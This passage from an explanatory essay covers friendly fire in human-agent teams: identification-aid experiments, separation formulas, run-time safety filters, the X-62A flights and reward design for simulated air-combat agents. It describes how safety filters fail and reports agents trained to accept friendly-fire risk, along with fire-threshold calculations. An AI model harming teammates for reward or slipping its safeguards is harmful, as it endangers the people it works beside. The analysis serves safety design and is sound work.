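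Kogler ran the most realistic of these experiments. Twelve US military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up silhouettes 75 to 200 metres away. In each run, five silhouettes in standard US camouflage counted as friends and ten in a tiger-stripe pattern counted as threats. Each silhouette stayed up for three to four seconds, or until hit. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light. When they had the aid, they pressed a switch on the rifle and heard either "friend" or "unknown". One version of the aid recognised all five friends, and the other recognised three. Before each run, Kogler told the soldiers which version they had.

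| Light through the goggles | Friends shot without an aid | With the 60% aid | With the 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The soldiers shot 83 of 180 friends without an aid, 38 with the unreliable aid and none with the perfect one. They missed the chance to shoot about one threat in ten with or without the aid. Kogler had expected querying targets to slow the soldiers down, but it didn't. A query took 1.9 seconds on average, but the total time to the first shot at a threat was 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 without, presumably because the answer sped up the decision.

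The more worrying result concerns the 72 friends that the 60 percent aid failed to recognise. No soldier shot more than two friends in a run with this aid, and with the perfect aid nobody shot a target marked "friend". If the soldiers also spared every marked friend when using the 60 percent aid, then all 38 friends they shot were among the 72 it failed to recognise. They would then have shot 53 percent of these unrecognised friends, compared with 46 percent of all friends without an aid. With the darkest goggles, the figure would be 17 of 24, or 71 percent, compared with 68 percent without an aid. So the unreliable aid seems to have protected the friends it recognised and done nothing for the others. Kogler warns that misuse of an unreliable aid could increase friendly fire. In this experiment the total fell at every light level, but the warning still makes sense for friends the aid fails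 to recognise.

The soldiers' trust in "unknown" was understandable, because only two of the 12 silent targets in each run were friendly; the other ten were threats. In the sky with 90 friends and 10 enemies, an aid of the same quality would leave 78 percent of silent aircraft friendly, so habits learned on Kogler's range would be disastrous there.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, had 91 college students judge whether each of 226 slides of military terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. Some had help from an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Whatever the aid's reliability, students were more likely to wrongly rely on it (probability 0.27) than to wrongly reject it (0.13). Because the students only had to detect soldiers, the experiment didn't measure how often people mistake friends for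 enemies.

Bryant and Smith did measure such errors when they compared the two routes. Twenty-four volunteers guarded a checkpoint in a modified version of the video game *Unreal Tournament 2004*, where friends and enemies walked into view one at a time. The volunteers worked without help, with a light on the rifle that turned blue for a friend, or with a handheld map of friendly positions. Both aids significantly reduced shootings of friends and increased shootings of enemies, and their effects did not differ significantly. However, both aids worked perfectly, which is when one would least expect a difference between them.

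Expectations can also affect people's errors. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions led them to expect a threat, they mistook friends and neutrals for enemies marginally more often but were no better at spotting real enemies. An agent that announces "threat likely" might have the same effect on its human teammates.

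### Does it help to tell people about the errors?

Bryant also summarises a 2009 study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on a simulated rifle-mounted aid. Participants were poor at estimating the aid's reliability, but their trust and reliance became more appropriate when the researchers told them the true figure.

Wang and her co-authors used signal detection theory to judge whether people relied on the aid appropriately. A simple accuracy score mixes sensitivity, which is how well someone tells friends from enemies, with response bias, which is how readily they shoot in general, but signal detection theory measures them separately. The best bias depends on how many targets are hostile and how bad each kind of mistake is, so the researchers calculated it for each condition and compared it with what people did. Someone who shot at "unknown" targets too readily was relying too much on the aid.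 Bryant reports the effect on reliance but doesn't separately count friends shot, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that disclosure protects teammates.

In a follow-up experiment, participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability information was part of the identification signal than when it appeared separately. They also told friends from enemies better when a symbol faded as the aid became less reliable.

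In a second experiment, Bryant and Smith found that warning volunteers about a lag in their handheld map made no detectable difference to how many friends they shot. They tested another 24 people and later discarded one person's data. The map was accurate in the first and last rounds and lagged by ten seconds in the two middle rounds. The researchers told the volunteers about the lag only before the second of these. The volunteers shot significantly more friends in both lagged rounds, though they still hit more than 90 percent of the enemies.

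The warned round always came after the unwarned one, so some volunteers may already have noticed the lag, and a warning given at the start might have done more. Even so, a warning about lag is probably less useful than one about missed friends, because it is harder to act on. Someone who knows that an aid misses two friends in five can simply treat "unknown" with more caution, but someone who knows that a map is ten seconds old has to work out where each friend has gone since then, with a possible enemy already in view.

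The experiment also shows why errors against friends need their own measure. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of enemies shot, F is the share of friends shot, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. If H stays at 95 percent while F rises from 5 to 20 percent, sensitivity falls from 3.3 to 2.5. Bryant and Smith found no significant change in sensitivity even though shootings of friends had clearly increased, so a ten-second lag would have seemed harmless by that measure alone. The combined measure was probably too noisy with 23 people and hit rates near the maximum.

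Two other studies suggest that telling people more about an automated aid has limited benefits. In a mine-detection task, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that disclosing the aid's false-alarm rate did not improve people's ability to tell mines from other objects, though it still recommends disclosure to encourage appropriate reliance. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not help them use an aid more accurately. Neither study measured how often people mistook friends for threats.

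### Choices for the designer

A person made the final decision in all the shooting experiments. An agent that acts by itself needs explicit rules for "unknown", which it can't have if its program only allows the values "friend" and "not friend".

The display should also distinguish between a query that got no answer and one that never went out. On Bryant and Smith's simulated rifle, an unlit lamp meant "not a friend". That was fine in the simulation, where the lamp always worked, but in the field a flat battery would also leave it dark. An especially important requirement in the project that Bryant summarises was confirmation that the aid had been activated. "Asked twice, no reply" would be a better message than a dark lamp or a red symbol, which suggests an enemy. The follow-up experiment supports putting the aid's current reliability in the same symbol. A percentage such as "31 percent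 friendly" would be even more informative, but only if someone keeps the assumed mix of friends and enemies up to date.

A sensible starting rule for when to wait or ask is that the agent may call off an attack because of a reply but may never treat silence as permission to attack. Holding fire on the 14.5 silent aircraft spares 4.5 friends but lets 10 enemies come closer. The agent's threshold for acting determines how much risk it accepts on each side, and the right threshold depends on what the enemies could do.

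Teams often have time to learn more before deciding. Suppose a jet is 20 kilometres from a ship, flying towards it at 250 metres per second, and the team must decide before it comes within 10. That leaves 40 seconds, enough to repeat the query, try the radio and check which friendly flights are due back. If the jet first appears at 12 kilometres, the team has only eight seconds, which may only be enough to repeat the query. An agent could run the quickest useful checks itself and bring in a person early enough for them to act. People should decide in advance what happens when time runs out.

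When the agent asks, it should pass on what it knows and what it could not check. A recommendation without that information may do harm. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which random advice from a robot cut people's accuracy by about 20 percent, although they were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian ally than one of an enemy.

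The choice is easier for the search robot in the hotel. If firefighters wear radio tags, a warm shape with no tag signal might be a firefighter with a dead tag, a hotel guest or a smouldering chair. The robot should slow down for all of them, because the guest deserves as much protection as the firefighter, and it loses only a few seconds if the shape is a chair.

**When the aid is degraded.** The first step is to detect the fault, which the system can do by regularly querying friends already identified by other means, such as aircraft that have just taken off from the carrier. If friends normally reply 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, three known friends in a row will fail to answer only once in 8,000 times, so three silences in a row should raise an alarm about the equipment. A check like this might have alerted the sailors on the Gettysburg.

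The system should then change how it treats a missing reply, because a warning alone leaves the user to work out what the missing reply means. If the measured reply rate drops to 60 percent, the system should use the 78 percent figure for every "unknown". If the IFF has stopped working, the display should show that it has failed and give no result. On a map with old positions, each friend could appear as a circle that grows with time. For someone who might be running at 5 metres per second, the circle would have a radius of 50 metres after ten seconds. Deleting old positions would be worse, because users might conclude that anyone standing in an empty spot is an enemy. Growing circles would need their own test, since these experiments did not include them.

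Even a perfect identification aid would solve only part of the problem. Bryant's project found that what soldiers learn before a mission about the enemy, the terrain and the local culture was a primary contributor to correct identification, and existing aids did not provide this knowledge. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, likewise treats identification as one half of the problem and knowledge of the wider situation as the other. Where both are poor, commanders have to restrict who operates where. According to *Who Goes There*, the danger of friendly fire was the main constraint on using defensive fighters and anti-aircraft missiles in the same area.

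## Keeping the agent and the person safely apart

Deconfliction should protect people even when an agent mistakes a teammate for a threat or fails to notice them. It limits where the agent may go, how fast it may move and when it may act, regardless of what the agent has concluded about who is nearby. If the search robot in the hotel mistakes a crouching firefighter for debris, a rule that it must stop a metre short of anything warm will still keep it from running over her foot.

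The limits that keep a robot safely away from a person have to be enforced outside the robot's learned policy. Penalizing collisions during training makes them less likely, but a separate program or a physical switch can block a command that would cause one. The program should have its own sensors where possible, because a fault in a shared camera would cause both the robot and its safeguard to fail.

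### Separation by plan

The simplest method is to keep the agent and the person in different places, or in the same place at different times. Air traffic controllers call this procedural separation. Suppose a helicopter crew and a drone that picks its own route both have to search a flooded valley. Planners could give each one bank of the river, keep the drone below 100 metres and the helicopter above 200, or have the drone leave before the helicopter arrives. Where there are weapons, commanders can also declare a no-fire area, into which nobody may shoot without permission from the headquarters that declared it. Software can enforce all these rules by checking each planned move or shot against a map and a clock.

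None of this requires detecting or recognising anyone, so it works at night, in smoke and with a dead transponder. A return route well away from the Patriot batteries would have protected the Tornado's crew despite their broken IFF. But the people who control the weapons need the same plan as everyone else, and the cruiser Gettysburg had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

Procedural separation fails when one team member acts on a new plan before the others receive it. Suppose the helicopter crew see a man on a roof and descend towards him at 5 metres per second, reaching the drone's layer in 20 seconds. If their message takes a minute to reach the drone through its operator, they spend 40 seconds in that layer while the drone is still following the old plan.

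Planners can leave wider gaps, but these reduce search time. If the drone could leave the valley up to two minutes late and the helicopter could arrive up to four minutes early, a five-minute gap still allows a minute of overlap. A six-minute gap is just enough to prevent overlap, but when both are on time, the valley goes unsearched for those six minutes.

Permissions that expire are probably a better answer. For example, the drone could have permission to stay in its layer only while it receives a renewal every ten seconds. The crew could stop the renewals with one button as they begin to descend, which would give the drone at least ten seconds to move aside. A lost message would then delay the search without endangering anyone, although a poor radio link would keep interrupting it.

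Factories long used fences to keep workers out while robots ran. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) noted in 2016 that these fences often made it impossible to automate jobs that also need a person's help.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Instead of relying on a fence, a robot can measure its distance from the nearest person and adjust its speed. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors two areas around the robot. The robot runs at full speed while the outer "warning field" is empty, slows steadily as someone crosses it, and stops when they enter the inner "protective field".

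The size of the inner field depends on the protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot. ISO published a formula for it in 2016, in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) then moved most of that specification into ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the distance formulas are now in Annex L, a binding part of the standard. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the 2016 formula as:

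Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sp is the protective separation distance.
- Sh is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- Sr is how far the robot moves while it is still reacting, before it starts to brake.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
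- Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to brake evenly to a halt. The second column of figures is for a slower sensor that adds 0.3 seconds to the reaction time.

| Contribution | 0.1 s reaction | 0.4 s reaction |
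|---|---|---|
| Person's movement (Sh) | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 m |
| Robot's movement before braking (Sr) | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 m |
| Robot's movement while braking (Ss) | ½ × 1 × 0.4 = 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total before C, Zd and Zr | 1.10 m | 1.88 m |

The 0.3-second delay adds 0.78 metres because the agent and the person approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second. Halving the braking time would save only 0.42 metres, so a designer with a slow camera should probably fix the camera before buying better brakes.

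C can matter just as much. *3D detection zone*, a guide by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV, 2026), sets C at 0.85 metres to cover an outstretched arm if the sensor cannot reliably detect arms, but at only 0.39 metres if it can detect the upper arm. With the faster reaction, the total would be 1.95 metres for the first sensor and 1.49 metres for the second, before adding the position uncertainties.

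The robot can also use the relationship in reverse, to work out how fast it may go at the current distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the limit as:

v = √(w² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − w

Here w is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking deceleration, T is its reaction time, S is the current distance between them, and C now covers all the sensing uncertainty. With the same brakes (2.5 metres per second squared) and C set to zero, a robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds may move at 1 metre per second when the person is 1.10 metres away and at 0.41 metres per second when the person is 0.5 metres away. A robot that reacts in 0.4 seconds may move at only 0.41 metres per second when the person is 1.10 metres away, and must already have stopped when the person is 0.5 metres away.

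The standard walking speed is 1.6 metres per second. DGUV reports a test in which 20 people did assembly work at a real turntable next to a virtual robot, and their movements confirmed the figure. For a firefighter who runs at 5 metres per second, the 1.10-metre separation distance would become 2.80 metres, and a robot set up for walkers would still be moving when she reached it. ISO 10218-2 does not cover her because it deals with industrial workplaces, and Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2* (2025) lists law enforcement, military and airborne uses among its exclusions. The same calculation applies in those settings, but designers have to measure the speeds and delays themselves.

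### Limiting the force of contact

Another approach, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but not to hurt them. The robot must be slow, light or soft enough that any contact stays below set limits on force and pressure. The 2025 standard lists limits for 29 regions of the body. It also distinguishes an impact, after which the person can recoil, from clamping, which traps a body part against something, as the search robot's wheel does to the firefighter's foot.

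The speed limit follows from the energy of the collision. If the body part behaves like a spring of stiffness k, pressing it until the force reaches F takes energy F²/2k. Setting this equal to the energy of the impact gives the limit in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning*:

v = (F/√k) × √(1/m + 1/M)

where m is the moving mass of the robot and M is the mass of the body part. Take invented but plausible values of 150 newtons for F, 25,000 newtons per metre for k and 40 kilograms for M. A robot with a moving mass of 10 kilograms may then touch the person at 0.34 metres per second, and one of 40 kilograms at 0.21. Both are much slower than walking pace.

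Unlike separation monitoring, force limiting protects a person whom the sensors have missed. But it keeps the robot slow all the time and is useless for a machine that carries a blade or a weapon. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring to remain the better choice for many jobs that need higher speeds.

A robot can run fast while people are far away and slow to a speed that keeps contact forces safe when they come close. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, built such a system with cameras for a robot that tightened screws on an engine block. The robot finished the job over 15 percent faster than a version with a standard laser scanner. Only one person took part, and the researchers measured working time and contact forces, not injuries.

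### A filter between the policy and the motors

Slowing down along a fixed path is a crude response, since a small sidestep might be enough. A run-time safety filter is a program that checks each command from the policy, passes safe commands on unchanged, and replaces unsafe ones with the closest safe command. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) points out that such a filter can work with any source of commands, so nobody has to understand the neural network that produces them.

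Many filters use a control barrier function, a method that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, helped to establish. The designer writes down a safety margin h(x), where x is the current state, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and the person. The state is safe when h(x) is zero or more. The function qualifies as a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available command u satisfies

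∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the margin's rate of change, where f(x) describes how the state would change without any command and B(x)u is the effect of the command. On the right, α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows. The margin may therefore shrink, but the fastest rate allowed falls as the margin does, reaching zero when no margin is left. A system that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition stays safe.

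Every few milliseconds, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, it finds the one with the smallest squared difference from the policy's command, ‖u − u_policy‖².

Suppose the search robot must stay at least half a metre from a firefighter and is now 0.8 metres away, so the margin h is 0.3 metres. If the designer sets α(h) to 2h and the firefighter is standing still, the robot may approach at no more than 0.6 metres per second. A command to approach at 0.4 metres per second passes through unchanged, and a command of 1.0 is reduced to 0.6. If the firefighter instead walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the limit becomes 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so the robot has to back away at 1 metre per second or faster.

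A robot with its back to a wall cannot back away, and then no safe command exists. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety conditions can conflict with the motors' limits in this way. It gives tests that detect such conflicts in advance, but only for systems with fairly simple mathematics.

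Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, applied the method to the separation rule. Their margin is the smallest distance there would be between robot and person if the robot braked now, minus a buffer of 25 centimetres. In a simulation of just over four hours with recorded human movements, a robot with ordinary separation monitoring completed 41 rounds of a pick-and-place task. A robot whose filter also let it sidestep completed 994 rounds, but it reached only 63 percent of its target points and swerved into the operator's workspace. A third version, which could slow down but sidestep only a little, completed 789 rounds and reached 93 percent of the points.

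Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but their own test with a real robot and a live person showed limits to that guarantee. When the person moved quickly towards the robot, the margin sometimes fell below zero while the robot was still moving towards the person, because the motors could not reverse it in time. The researchers suggest a larger buffer, which would bring back some of the stops.

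### The X-62A flights

The F-16 already has a collision avoidance system that takes control if the jet is about to hit the ground or another aircraft and the pilot is not steering clear. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the system has saved a number of lives. Such systems predict the jet's path and act only at the last moment when an escape manoeuvre would still work, so they rarely interfere with the pilot. They are a backup, and pilots still have to watch the terrain.

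The main example of a learned policy flying close to human pilots comes from the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test agents that had learned dogfighting in simulation, over billions of runs according to the programme manager. Early agents won all five simulated fights against human pilots, but Defense News reports that their training had not yet covered safety rules, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. The developers added those limits before the real flights.

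The flights began in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot for two weeks, progressing from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, though Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the 21 flights before the dogfights. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds, and a sensing delay of 0.3 seconds would have taken up more than a quarter of that time. The flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

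Safety pilots in the X-62A had a switch to disengage the AI, and Kohler reports that they never had to use it during the dogfights. These accounts mention no breach of the training rules, but they don't explicitly say that the agents followed every rule. The Air Force and DARPA withheld some results, including how often the AI won.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about safety in a team. The human pilots were opponents in an exercise, so the agents never had to work out what a partner needed or stay out of a partner's way. The sample is also small. Even if none of the 21 flights had a takeover, the true rate could be as high as 13 percent of flights, using a standard 95 percent confidence bound. The software also kept changing, so the last version was tested on only some of those flights.

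Uncrewed aircraft that the Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft have since begun to fly beside crewed ones as partners. Anduril's YFQ-44A made its first test flight in October 2025, flying semi-autonomously (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). In September 2026, a rival design flew next to two crewed fighters to prepare for joint operations (D'Urso, 2026, *FQ-42 Vengeance CCA Flies Alongside F-35 Lightning II*). A month later, an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 in flight by giving it high-level instructions (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

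In November several of the uncrewed aircraft flew in formation and practised long-range air combat (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By early December a YFQ-42 had launched an air-to-air missile in a test (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). These flights are closer to real teamwork than the X-62A's dogfights were, but they are demonstrations and do not establish how often such an aircraft would endanger its human partners.

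### How separation fails

Every method except planned separation and force limiting depends on detecting the person in time. Bricher and Müller had to allow for up to 1.4 metres of human movement during their system's delays. Some of the system's distance estimates were off by more than half a metre when the person was over five metres from the camera, and it failed to detect people in certain poses. The formula's Zd term allows for error in a detected person's position, but not for a failure to detect the person.

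The layout of a detection zone can leave gaps. In a field test that DGUV describes, 41 of 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over crawled under an invisible detection zone that began 30 centimetres above the floor, but only one got under a zone that began at 20 centimetres. Firefighters crawl to stay below smoke, so a robot that scans at knee height could miss the people it works with.

When a robot loses sight of a person, it should assume the person is still approaching and never treat a missing reading as evidence that the area is empty. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second could be 80 centimetres closer after half a second without a new reading, and the robot should slow down accordingly.

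A cautious robot can stop so often, and work so slowly, that people switch off its safeguards. In Parma and colleagues' simulation, the robot with ordinary monitoring took six minutes per round, compared with 19 seconds for the version that completed 789 rounds. Few supervisors with a deadline would accept six-minute rounds. DGUV found that some people keep well clear of a detection zone, while others take the shortest route and accept an occasional stop. It warns that frequent unwanted stops give people a reason to tamper with the system.

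A safeguard that people leave on can therefore protect them better than a stricter one that they sometimes switch off. If a strict system prevents 99 percent of collisions while it is on, but the crew switch it off a tenth of the time, it prevents about 89 percent overall, which is worse than a looser system that prevents 95 percent and always stays on. Good design can also reduce the number of stops. In DGUV's test with 20 people, a rounded zone led to significantly fewer intrusions than a box-shaped one, and a warning area led to fewer than floor markings did.

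Stopping is not always safe. A search robot that halts in a narrow corridor can block a firefighter's way out, and one that halts on her foot keeps crushing it. Safety filters can cause similar problems. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filter can create unwanted resting points, where the robot stops short of its goal, and loops that it repeats endlessly.

Some machines are dangerous to stop suddenly. An aeroplane must keep moving to stay in the air, and a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its stride. Engineers can therefore measure a worst case, but they cannot yet certify a safe distance.

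A robot can also cause harm by moving when it should stay still. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a self-driving taxi in San Francisco misjudged its situation and pulled over, dragging a pedestrian. Pulling over is normally a sensible precaution, so designers need to choose a fallback for each situation. The search robot might retreat into the nearest doorway, lift its wheel off whatever it has just rolled onto, and stand still only when it is not in anyone's way.

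Restarting needs the same care, as the Patriot launch that killed the F/A-18's pilot showed. Industrial robots use a restart interlock, so resetting the robot after a stop only makes movement possible, and a person must then give a separate command to start it.

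## Training the agent not to hurt or obstruct its partners

Training can make a policy issue fewer dangerous commands for a safety filter to block. This protects people when the filter misses something. It also means the filter stops the agent less often, so people are less tempted to switch the filter off. The simplest method is to subtract from the agent's reward whenever it harms a teammate, but it is hard to decide how much to subtract.

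### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose an agent must decide whether to fire at an aircraft that is hostile with probability p. Hitting an enemy earns g points, hitting a friend costs c points, and holding fire earns nothing. Firing is then worth pg − (1 − p)c on average, which is above zero when

p > c/(g + c)

With g = 1 and c = 9, the agent does best by firing only when it is more than 90 percent sure. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to g, so g = 10 and c = 90 would give the same result.

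Now suppose that waiting costs w points, perhaps because a missile could be on its way. Firing beats waiting when pg − (1 − p)c > −w, so the threshold becomes

p > (c − w)/(g + c)

With w = 2, the agent's threshold for firing, the probability that a target is hostile, drops from 0.9 to 0.7. The sensors are no worse and the penalty for killing a friend is the same, but the agent now fires at targets with up to a 30 percent chance of being friendly, instead of 10 percent. The silent aircraft from the identification example, 69 percent likely to be hostile, is just below the threshold, so the agent doesn't fire at it. If w rises to 2.2, the agent fires at that aircraft, and if w reaches 9, it fires at every target.

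To restore the 0.9 threshold, a designer has to raise c from 9 to 29. It may be better to change how the reward penalizes waiting. A flat deduction per second is easy to program, but it penalizes the agent for waiting even when the target is a friend. If the reward deducts points for waiting only when the target is hostile, the threshold is c/(g + c + w), or 0.75 in this example, and it never reaches zero however large w becomes.

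Waiting can also bring information. If waiting would establish the aircraft's identity for certain, and the agent could still fire afterwards, firing immediately is better only when p > 1 − w/c, or 0.78. An agent trained in a simulator that never provides further information will therefore learn to fire too early for situations where the aircraft might answer a second radio call.

These thresholds describe the behaviour that training pushes towards, provided that the simulated mix of friends, enemies and deadlines resembles the real one.

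### Friendly fire in simulated dogfights

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) tested a friendly-fire penalty on teams of simulated fighter aircraft. Software flew every aircraft on both sides, and no person took part.

The aircraft flew at constant altitude. Each team of two had an agile aircraft with rockets and a cannon that reached 2 kilometres, and a slower one with only a cannon, which reached 4.5 kilometres. A cannon shot could destroy any aircraft in a narrow cone ahead of the shooter, with a probability of 70 percent for the agile type and 85 percent for the slower one. The policy received the positions of the nearest enemy and the nearest friend, always correctly identified, so friendly kills presumably happened because a teammate was in the line of fire.

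The basic reward gave 1 to 2 points for a kill. It subtracted 2 for destroying a friend, 2 for being shot down by an enemy and 5 for leaving the area. By the formula above, a shot that will hit somebody is worth taking under this reward once the chance of hitting an enemy exceeds 50 to 67 percent, which is not very cautious. Discounting also encouraged some haste. With γ set to 0.95 and the simulator's typical 0.1-second step, a kill one second later was worth about 40 percent less.

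Selmonaj and colleagues compared this basic reward with a version called "Friendly Punishment", which also took 2 points from the aircraft that its teammate had hit. In 1,000 test fights against opponents that followed scripted rules, agents trained with Friendly Punishment killed fewer teammates, but they also killed slightly fewer enemies and had notably more draws. The researchers kept the basic reward, which gave better combat results, and concluded that "accepting the risk of friendly fire can still enhance combat performance".

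That conclusion is reasonable for simulated aircraft, but a commander with people in those aircraft might be quite happy with a draw, which in these fights meant that at least one aircraft on each side was still flying when time ran out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the extra penalty turns 50 wins per 1,000 fights into draws and prevents 20 friendly kills. Giving up two and a half wins to save one drone may be a bad trade, but few people would say so if the drone were a crewed jet.

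A human partner would make mistakes more serious and would also change how the agent has to be trained. The extra penalty points were deducted from the victim's reward, and the shooter and the victim had separate neural networks that shared only one layer. The penalty therefore mainly trained the victim, and some of the improvement probably came from aircraft learning to keep out of each other's way. A person would not learn from those deductions, so the penalty has to apply to the shooter. The agent also has to do most of the avoiding, even though a person flies less predictably than a network and the agent may receive their position late.

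The reward also did not penalize near misses. A teammate in the agile aircraft's cone survived 30 percent of shots, but a pilot who had just flown through a partner's cannon fire would not consider the shot harmless. Penalizing the agent for every shot fired with a teammate in the cone would cover these cases and give it ten examples to learn from for every seven it gets from hits alone.

A separate "commander" policy, trained later, decided whether each aircraft should attack or escape, and which enemy to attack. Its reward did not include the friendly-kill penalty, so the reward did not directly discourage choosing an enemy with a teammate in front.

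Other work on air combat often has no such penalty at any level. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), a three-dimensional follow-up, lists penalties of 0.1 points per shot and 5 for crashing or being shot down, but none for hitting a friend. The policies that aim and fire were trained in one-against-one fights and observe only their own aircraft and the nearest enemy, so they could not detect a teammate in the line of fire even if the reward penalized hitting one. The reward in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) consists of the result of the fight, positional advantage and the avoidance of incoming missiles. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) comes closer, because the whole team loses points when an aircraft is destroyed, but it has no separate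 penalty for causing the loss.

These omissions do no damage in a simulator where shots pass through friendly aircraft, but they would matter a great deal if the resulting policy flew an aircraft next to a crewed one. The Swiss group has built a link that lets people fly with or against its agents from a simulator cockpit. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) describe the link in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* but report no results with people. They want agents to remain "supportive rather than autonomous" where lives are at stake.

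### Should the agent share its partner's reward?

Instead of listing every harm, designers can give the agent a share of its partner's reward. The agent then loses reward when its partner does, so it has some incentive to avoid causing those losses.

The evidence from air combat is mixed. In their two-dimensional fights, Selmonaj and colleagues tried a third reward that added half of the teammates' rewards to each agent's own, and it produced the worst combat results of the three. The agile aircraft earned more and the slower ones earned less. The researchers suspected "lazy agents", which collect points for work that others do. When all agents receive the same points, it is hard to determine during training whose actions earned them, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

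In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained agents with a reward for the whole team, based on speed and how directly each aircraft points at its opponents. When they tried individual rewards, such as for getting close to an opponent, the agents pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings of the team-trained agents recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training.

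The two results contradict each other less than they appear to. Dantas and colleagues describe their comparison as informal, and their two learning aircraft were of the same type and shared one policy, so there was no weaker partner to fall idle. Neither project measured harm to teammates under shared rewards. I don't expect a shared reward to replace an explicit penalty, because injuring a partner lowers the shared total only by the points the partner would otherwise have earned, which may be almost nothing near the end of a mission.

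Dantas and colleagues also used hand-written rules for collision avoidance, threat reactions and formation flight, and trained only the part that decides how to engage, so the reward has fewer dangers to cover.

### Capping the expected harm

A penalty requires someone to say how many points an injury is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces that question with one that a safety officer can answer more easily, namely how many injuries per mission are tolerable. The training program looks for the policy π that solves

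maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here E means the average over many missions, r is the reward at each step as before, c is the harm at each step (say, 1 for knocking a person down and 0 otherwise), and d is the cap. Many versions discount the harm too, which is unwise for short missions. With γ = 0.99, an injury at step 200 would count only 13 percent as much as one at the start.

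A common way to solve the problem is to turn the cap back into a penalty whose size adjusts itself. The program trains the agent to maximise the reward minus λ times the harm, where λ, the multiplier, is a price in points. After each round of training it measures the average harm, H, and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent causes more harm than the cap allows, harm becomes more expensive. If it causes less, harm becomes cheaper.

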